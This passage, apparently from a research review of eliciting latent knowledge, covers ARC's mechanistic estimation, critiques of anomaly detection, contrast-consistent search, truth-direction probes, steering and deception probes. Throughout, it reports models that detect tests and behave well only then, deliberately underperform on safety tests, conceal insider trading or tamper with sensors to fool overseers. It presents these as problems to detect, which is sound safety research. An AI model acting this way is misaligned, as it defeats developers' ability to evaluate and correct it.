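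E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The left side is the squared error of the estimate, and the right side is the average squared error of sampling. The extra input c is a randomly chosen context, so π has to be useful for a whole range of questions that nobody has chosen in advance. Without c, π could simply contain the right answer.

The last requirement is that G be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. In a June 2026 ARC overview, one researcher, presenting his own view, gives the working rule that an algorithm must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles behaviour that has been checked.

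The overview's example is a function λ that equals +1 when a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion). Suppose we evaluate λ at 1,000 of them and the results add up to 40 (an invented figure). Sampling estimates the overall average as the average of the checked values, 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic estimator is built on the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its value at one number gives no information about its value at another. Its estimate for every unchecked number is therefore zero, and its overall estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

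The presumption is good here. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so 0.04 is almost entirely noise. But the same estimator does very badly on a function that always equals +1, as the table shows.

| Function | Sum over 1,000 points | Sampling | Mechanistic, with no explanation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 40 | 0.04 | 0.00000004 | Typically within about 0.00003 of zero, if values behave like coin flips |
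| Always +1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0000009 | 1 |

For the constant function, the estimator may not return 1 until it receives an explanation of why the output is always 1. ARC believes that a short explanation exists whenever there is such a pattern. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages out to zero in the long run, but not that its values are unrelated in the sense the estimator relies on. If they are related, ARC conjectures that someone could describe the relation and give it to the estimator as advice.

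Under this rule, even a thousand results of +1 in a row do not allow the algorithm to assume that the next will be +1. The rule exists because training has heavily optimised a network's weights to produce outputs that look good to us. A model that behaves well on every input tested may do so only because it detects tests, and more samples of the same kind would not reveal this. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator poses the same sort of problem. ARC also applies the rule to parts of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the algorithm may not assume that they do so on others.

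ARC aims only to match sampling because some functions have too little structure for an algorithm to do much better. Suppose the output depends on just the first ten bits of the input and is otherwise effectively random. An algorithm that uses this fact can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average. If it has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling, because there is no further structure to use. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have plenty of structure.

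An explanation is also useful only if someone can find it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a trained network might be just as opaque. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it. In this version of the conjecture, finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the network.

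### Random multilayer perceptrons

The most developed result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest deep networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) choose the weights at random, fix them, and estimate that network's average output over random inputs.

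Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. To keep this manageable, it tracks only summary statistics called cumulants, up to a chosen order K. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones describe how the activations vary, singly and in pairs. Higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For networks with n activations per layer, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

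Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to bring the squared error down to about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them. In tests with the more common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, and 256 activations per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4.

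The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues measured how often an activation in the last hidden layer exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Once an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing that its probability is zero. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller, about 1 in 570,000. If this worked for a real model, developers could estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened in testing, and train the model to reduce that chance.

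But these networks are untrained, so they contain no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder inductive step remaining. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants may become important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track, updated at every step of training. The comparisons with sampling also count arithmetic operations, not running time. The algorithm often runs slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

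Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. The small network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the estimates lose their guarantees once training begins. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center also reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. It has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

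### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. In 2025 he published his objections in a series of posts, with ARC's support.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and analyzing its weights won't reveal a deeper reason. An explanation therefore has to take some regularities as given, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which ones. If "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" can be one of them, the explanation doesn't help determine whether the model is deceiving anyone.

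He also doubted that the search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing any theory that connects them. A search that rewards deep explanations could put all its effort into rediscovering gravity and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception.

Anomaly detection can also raise false alarms in situations that are new but harmless. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends nanobots to carry off the diamond, though no trusted scene contained nanobots. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the method may well raise an alarm. Loosening the definition of "usual" could make the method miss real betrayals. An AI that always does whatever will gain it power in the long run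 behaves well in training for that reason, and might betray its developers for the same reason, which a loose definition could count as usual.

ARC proposed a way to tell tampering from harmless novelty, based on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we delete half of an honest plan's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If we delete half of a tampering plan's actions, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. In Matolcsi's counterexample, a robber attacks the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's defences leaves some cameras compromised and others intact, so the honest plan looks like tampering. By his account, ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.

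One ARC researcher conceded in reply that false alarms and unexplained regularities were among the objections that worried him most. He said he valued the work mainly as a step towards a theory of heuristic arguments that people could apply to neural networks.

ARC had been willing to treat some facts about pure computation as brute facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. In 2026 it took the bolder position that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that brute facts come only from outside data. It prefers the simplest set of such facts from which the model's performance follows. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, which makes it a very poor starting point for an explanation.

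ARC also no longer plans to decide which behaviours deserve explaining. It wants a single explanation of the whole network, about as long as the network's list of weights. The estimator would use computing time to handle details that have no structure. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised but, as ARC acknowledges, more ambitious. It doesn't address the nanobots or the attack on the cameras, which are problems for anomaly detection even with good explanations.

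### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has not achieved its 2022 aim. The June 2026 overview says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Its author could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. ARC has mostly set the work aside, and anomaly detection is an optional part of its current plan. The overview also says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice.

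The main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This requires a function that recognises catastrophes, and a clever enough model might fool that function just as the screen fools the vault's owner. The overview describes telling a good outcome from one that only looks good to the user as a real technical problem and the most neglected part of the agenda. Better estimation will therefore not answer the question from 2021 unless ARC can also specify what to estimate.

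Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to automatically find explanations of models trained on real data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. His 50% estimate in 2021 was for the existence of a worst-case solution, so the two figures don't show a loss of confidence. He thinks it very likely that neural networks have good explanations, but less likely than not that finding one is about as easy as training the network.

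He regards the work as a backup in case more conventional methods fail, and he thinks 10% is enough to make it worth doing. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. The time available may be short. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

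## The case that truth can be read from a model's activations

ARC wants a method that would work on any network. Many experimenters have instead looked inside existing networks for something that separates true statements from false ones. For simple statements of fact, they usually find it, often with just a linear probe.

Burns, Ye and colleagues showed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) how to find such a probe without labels marking which statements are true. They noted that ELK is a worst-case problem in theory, but treated it as an empirical problem that people could make progress on with current models.

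### Contrast-consistent search

A probe normally learns from labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) replaces the labels with the logical rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. Burns and colleagues expected truth, and few other features of a text, to follow this rule.

The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token of each.

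The texts also differ in their last word, which is a much more obvious difference than whether they are true. CCS therefore averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, both groups are centred on zero and no longer form two separate clusters.

A linear probe then converts the activations of each text into a probability that the text is true. Write p(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) for the "No" text. Gradient descent adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

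[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, so it rewards confidence. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and a score above 0.5 means "yes".

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The answer score is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. The table compares this with three other cases.

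| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second term penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5. Such a probe is useless, but it is perfectly consistent, so the first term alone would give it the best possible loss. The second term wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could satisfy it by calling every text false.

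As the last row shows, a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so CCS can sort the texts into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options and kept whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This uses a little information from the labels and guarantees that CCS never scores below 50%, whereas competing methods can. In principle, conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. If we join a statement from each group with "and", the result must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one.

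### What CCS recovered

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, picking the right ending for a story and answering factual yes-no questions. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, obtained by asking the model the question and taking the answer to which it assigns a higher probability. Models often favour one answer, so the researchers moved the cut-off until the zero-shot answers split evenly. They also trained a probe on the correct labels to serve as a ceiling for CCS's accuracy.

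The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent. It leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot answers | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

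CCS was 4 points more accurate than the zero-shot answers on average, although more than half of that gain came from T5, and CCS did slightly worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the zero-shot answers and the labelled probe. When the wording of the prompt changed, its accuracy varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy did.

A model's activations must contain whatever it is about to output, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that output. Beating zero-shot answers by a few points therefore doesn't prove that CCS finds anything missing from the model's outputs. A better test is to make the outputs less accurate and see whether the probe's accuracy falls too.

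Burns and colleagues added a list of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, hoping that the model would continue the pattern even on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. This didn't affect most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with the same change.

Of all their results, this one looks most like eliciting latent knowledge, but it is weaker than it first appears. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that the models behaved much the same when the answers in the list were correct. The list may have lowered accuracy just because it was unlike the text the model was used to. The result also depended on where they read the activations. CCS held up in the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the input, but in the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0%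 to 73.5%. They didn't test any model that was actively lying. (Researchers later built models with deliberate false beliefs to get a cleaner test.)

Other results suggest that CCS finds something general. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews scored 71.8% on average across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. CCS also sometimes needed only a single contrast pair to find the direction.

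However, most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than from its loss. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. It scored 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Other researchers later proved that features unrelated to truth can also satisfy the CCS loss.

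### Probes trained on simple facts

Labels are easy to get for questions people can answer, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used such labels to train a probe called SAPLMA. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning about one topic. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each and read the activations at five layers. *LUMOS* (2026) applies the method to multiple-choice questions by giving each option a truth score and choosing the option with the highest score.

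Azaria and Mitchell's probe was accurate on statements like those in its training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed when they inserted "not" into the statements. The probe might have learned something that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama 2 models represent truth itself. They used fixed templates to write thousands of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and added negated versions and pairs joined with "and" or "or".

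A language model has to track how probable a text is, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. A probe could therefore look like a truth detector when it is only measuring probability. Negation can make the more probable statement false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, a model considers France the most probable country. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability in negated statements about translations from Spanish. They also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. On datasets where the likelier statement tends to be false, these probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements, so probability alone can't explain why the truth probes succeed.

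To find where a model stores the information, they copied activations from one input to another. One prompt asked whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and the other replaced Chicago with Toronto. They ran the Toronto prompt, saved its activations, and put them into the Chicago run one position at a time. The copies that pushed the model towards answering "TRUE" included those at the end of the statement and at the full stop after it. The model plausibly stores a summary of the whole statement there, including whether it is true, so they trained their probes on those activations.

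### The difference-of-means probe

Most linear probes use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the training examples. Marks and Tegmark showed that these weights may not point along the direction in which the model represents truth. If the model represents another feature in a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt the weights away from the truth direction to cancel that feature, because doing so improves classification of the examples.

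Their alternative, which they call mass-mean probing, is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

For the six invented statements about Paris, Oslo and other cities in the first section, the true ones average (1.0, 0.3) and the false ones (−0.2, 0.43). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (1.2, −0.13), with no step-by-step training. Nearly all of the difference is in the first activation. When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark add a correction for how the activations vary together, which restores the useful part of the tilt.

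On the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, this simple method was about as accurate as logistic regression. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, even though the two datasets have almost nothing in common except that some of the statements in each are true.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether the answers could be predicted from the wording of the statements alone. A classifier that saw only the words got 49% of the translations right after training on the comparisons, compared with 97% for the published probes on both models. The transfer therefore depends on something in the activations.

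The same check gave worse results for probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. The wording classifier got every answer wrong, as expected, because the same order of numbers is true in one case and false in the other. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 7%, so it had also mostly learned the order of the numbers. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%, which is close to guessing. Marks and Tegmark found that training on both kinds of comparison helped, because the order of the numbers then no longer predicts whether a statement is true.

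### Does the direction affect what the model says?

To check whether the model uses what the probes read, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations along each probe's direction and measured the effect on the model's answers. They gave the model a translation, asked whether it was true, and added the direction to the activations when the translation was false. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's output from that of an average false statement to that of an average true one.

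They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treated false statements exactly as it normally treats true ones. In an invented example, suppose the score is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and it averages −0.6 for false translations and +0.6 for true ones, a gap of 1.2. If adding the direction raises the average for false translations to +0.42, the increase is 1.02, and the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85.

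The table shows the actual effects on the 13-billion-parameter model, for probes trained on statements about cities and their negations.

| Probe | Making false statements look true | Making true statements look false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |

All three probes were about equally accurate at classifying the translations, but the difference-of-means direction had much more influence on the model's answers. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it labels a statement true or false.

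It doesn't settle what that something is. The difference-of-means direction between likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in this model, even though it predicted truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this, though truth and probability are correlated in the translations they used for the test. They also note that their statements are too uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

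### Why "not" defeated the probes

A probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. To explain this, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that the activations contain two directions related to truth. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The other, t_P, reverses under negation. Among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along it, but among negated statements the false ones do.

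They approximate the activations a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The difference between true and false statements is then 2(t_G + t_P) if they are affirmative and 2(t_G − t_P) if they are negated.

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements will therefore find t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements depends on

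(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G and t_P are equally strong, they cancel out on negated statements and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this, because t_P then cancels out and leaves t_G.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows all of these cases in one 32-layer model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for only about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in the early layers had an AUROC near zero on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues studied, the two directions were about equally strong. By the middle layers t_G was stronger, and probes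 trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too. The two directions may therefore be a stage in the model's computation, and some of the early failures may have come from reading activations at too early a layer.

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-direction pattern in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The pattern also held for German statements and for statements joined by "and" or "or". Their classifier uses t_G and a separate direction for whether a statement is negated. On topics left out of training, it was 93.9% accurate, about the same as logistic regression at 94.6% and ahead of CCS at 84.8%.

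They then tested the classifier on lies by putting Llama-3-8B in role-playing situations, such as that of an estate agent whose buyer asks about pests. In one version the house has termites and the agent badly needs the sale, and in the other the agent has nothing to hide. Although the classifier was trained only on simple facts, it distinguished lies from honest replies with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

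That is impressive transfer, but the test was small and fairly easy. Of 208 replies, it used only the 104 that one of the researchers had judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful. The situations also gave the model an obvious role to play, which is some way from a model deceiving its developers for reasons of its own. (Later detectors for deception were tested on harder cases.)

### Steering a model towards the truth

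If a direction affects a model's answers, moving the activations along it might make the answers more truthful. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tried this on LLaMA-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions. Many of the questions invite a common misconception, so a model that imitates people will tend to get them wrong.

Their method works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They trained a separate linear probe on each head's output. Many did no better than chance, while the best was 83.3% accurate. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs in the truthful direction each time the model produced a token. The shift was

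α σ θ,

where θ is the direction, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α is a strength chosen by the researchers. The shift is the same for every token, so developers can build it into the model permanently at almost no cost in computation.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. If it counted only truthfulness, a model could get full marks by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The table gives the scores before and after the shift for LLaMA-7B and two models that other developers made by training LLaMA to follow instructions.

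| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% |

A constant shift could not make these models so much more truthful unless the truth were already somewhere in them. But on LLaMA-7B, showing the model some worked examples worked better than the shift. The examples alone scored 49.5%, and adding the shift raised that only to 51.4%. Too strong a shift also made the models less helpful. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the scores imply that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

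The choice of direction again made a big difference. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the difference-of-means direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Using the trained probes' weights as the direction gave 34.8%, the CCS direction 33.4% and a random direction 31.2%. Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA, without adjusting them, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so the effect carried over but was much smaller.

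Zou and colleagues named this kind of work in *Representation Engineering*, where they looked for directions for truth and for other concepts, such as morality and emotion. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, divides the field into representation reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and representation control, which uses what reading finds to steer the model.

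For reading, Zou and colleagues give the model many texts that contain different amounts of a concept and ask it how much of the concept each one contains. They record the activations and fit a linear model to them, usually without labels. For a process such as lying, they compare prompts that require the model to do it with prompts that don't. Their methods improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over zero-shot answers. (This isn't comparable with the scores in the table, which also count whether an answer is informative.)

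These models were small by today's standards, and nobody would now use their scores to choose a method for making a model accurate. The scores still matter as evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior. A reporter that only reads the activations can't show this, which is one reason the experimenters took the results so seriously.

### What later tests found

A probe trained on labels might in theory learn to tell truth from falsehood by itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by replacing all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers. On statements about animals, probes on the randomized model had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while the same kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the real model. The truth direction must therefore come from the model's training.

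The same work tested models up to Llama-3.1-70B and found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical changes, such as negation, but less well to harder collections of questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* investigated why in four smaller models by gradually making the statements harder. For a statement such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", the model probably knows where each city is but also has to count. True and false statements of this kind separated only in later layers, as they did for arithmetic, and probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well to them. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, and could make a probe for simple facts more general.

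The early findings still hold for facts that a model can simply recall, and larger models generally give better results than the smallest ones. But a single direction, found at one layer with one kind of statement, does not mark the truth of every kind of statement. Researchers have adjusted their methods in response. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its probes mainly on data unlike their training data because of the failures with negation.

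All of these tests used models with at most about 70 billion parameters and statements whose truth people could determine. They replicate the basic finding, but extrapolating it to much more capable models needs a further argument.

### Why predicting text might lead a model to represent truth

Experimenters argue that models learn to represent whatever helps them predict the next token. A document that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, and one full of errors will probably contain more, so a model can make better predictions by tracking whether the text is true. It can learn to do this without being trained to be truthful, even from text that contains many falsehoods.

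In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed one way a linear truth direction can arise, using a very small model with a single layer. They trained it on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, within a few training steps. Over a longer period it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of later tokens. They also found supporting evidence in ordinary language models, though this doesn't prove that large models acquire their truth directions in the same way.

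The second half of the argument is that the direction should be easy to find. Networks often represent meaningful features, such as whether a review is positive, as linear directions. If truth is one of these features, a linear probe can serve as the honest reporter, and it is much simpler than a human simulator. A preference for simplicity would then favour the honest reporter, and the worst case, in which translation becomes very long, would not arise.

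This is the experimenters' strongest answer to the theorists, but a probe could still find an equally simple direction that tracks what people believe rather than what is true.

### How CCS was supposed to work on superhuman models

Collin Burns, who co-led the CCS work, was mainly interested in future language models that know much more than people do. He thought that training such models on human feedback would stop working. But for a method that uses no labels, questions that people can answer needn't be fundamentally different from questions they can't, so success on the first kind is some evidence that the method will work on the second.

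Burns guessed that current models may represent only something like "what a human would say is true", but he hoped that a superhuman model would also represent what the model itself takes to be true. He did not claim that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a person would say.

Burns supported this with a thought experiment in which a prompt contains many questions that no person can answer, each followed by the right answer. A very good predictor of text should continue with the right answer to the next question, if it knows it. Detecting that the earlier answers were true would help it do this. He put the chance that future models will represent truth in this way, or that developers could easily get them to, at about 75–80%.

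CCS might then find the wrong direction, so Burns proposed looking for every direction that satisfies the consistency rule. After finding one, researchers would search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they found no more. Burns expected only a handful, because it would be of little use to a model to represent what every possible person would think of every statement.

The last step is to choose between the candidates. Suppose one represents what people would say and the other represents what the model believes. On questions that are too hard for people, the first should give probabilities near 50%, while the second should still give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Researchers could therefore identify the model's own view without knowing the answers themselves.

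A third candidate might be a deceptive AI's answers, which would also be confident. Burns suggested that such a simulated deceiver has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, its lies should be easier to predict from its own representations than from those behind the honest answers, and that difference would distinguish the deceiver's answers from the honest ones.

This plan addresses the central difficulty of ELK more directly than the CCS experiments do, but it has gaps. Burns was unsure whether a model would work out if a sentence it was given is true, even if it had the knowledge to do so. The confidence test also assumes that human opinion becomes uncertain when questions get hard. That is enough to detect a direction that represents what an ordinary person would say, but the test might miss the better imitator from the 2021 game, which may be just as confident as the model where its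 human concepts mislead it.

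## The case for detectors and audits that need not be perfect

Burns's plan is meant for future models, but developers also have to decide whether to release the ones they have now. A method that catches many of those models' lies would help developers even if it didn't meet the worst-case standard.

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, make this argument for the study of models' internals in general. Their team at Google DeepMind studies mechanistic interpretability, a field whose most ambitious goal is to work out every algorithm inside a neural network. The team no longer pursues that goal, because it still seems far out of reach and partial understanding has already been useful. The team doesn't rule out that others will succeed with more time.

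The team now starts from a proxy task, a test on a current model where success would be real evidence of progress towards making AI safe. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designs new ones only if those fail. The team adopted this policy partly because of its own earlier mistake. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. It measured how well the features reconstructed the original activations, but it was unclear how much a better score mattered in practice. The team predicted that probes built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false when tested.

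Their main example comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and got a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) adds that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The steering removed only part of the problem, but that was enough to show that the 0% was wrong.

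Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. He argued for using several methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. Critics object that a field made up of such work isn't even trying to solve the underlying problem. Defenders reply that most progress in the world comes from partial improvements, and that waiting for a breakthrough could waste a lot of time.

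### Using a detector that makes mistakes

A detector rarely has to work alone. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026), developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute to choose which outputs a more compute-intensive classifier should check, because the probe alone would raise too many false alarms.

Suppose a model gives a million replies, of which 1,000 are lies (the numbers are invented). The probe catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies, so it flags 900 lies and about 50,000 honest replies. The expensive classifier reads only those flagged replies, about 5% of the traffic. It catches 90% of the lies among them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. People then receive about 810 lies and 500 honest replies, so most of what they review is worth their time.

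The example assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same kind of lie, the second adds much less. Researchers have therefore tested whether detectors that work on one kind of lie also work on others.

### Deception probes

An early detector from Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) asked the model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. A classifier then checked the answers for patterns typical of a model that had just lied, so the method didn't need to look inside the model.

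Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) returned to activations with probes meant to detect an intention to deceive, whereas earlier probes had mostly learned to separate true statements from false ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then feeds in the start of a reply, such as "The blue whale is the". The researcher then repeats this with the same words but tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. A linear probe is trained to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations on those words. The last five tokens of each reply are left out so that the probe can't succeed by detecting whether the finished sentence is true.

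The probe was trained only on simple facts, but it also worked on a model concealing insider trading and on one deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues put its AUROC on such tests above 0.96, and Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, quotes 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that such probes were not yet robust enough to be a defence on their own.

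### Lies that the model writes itself

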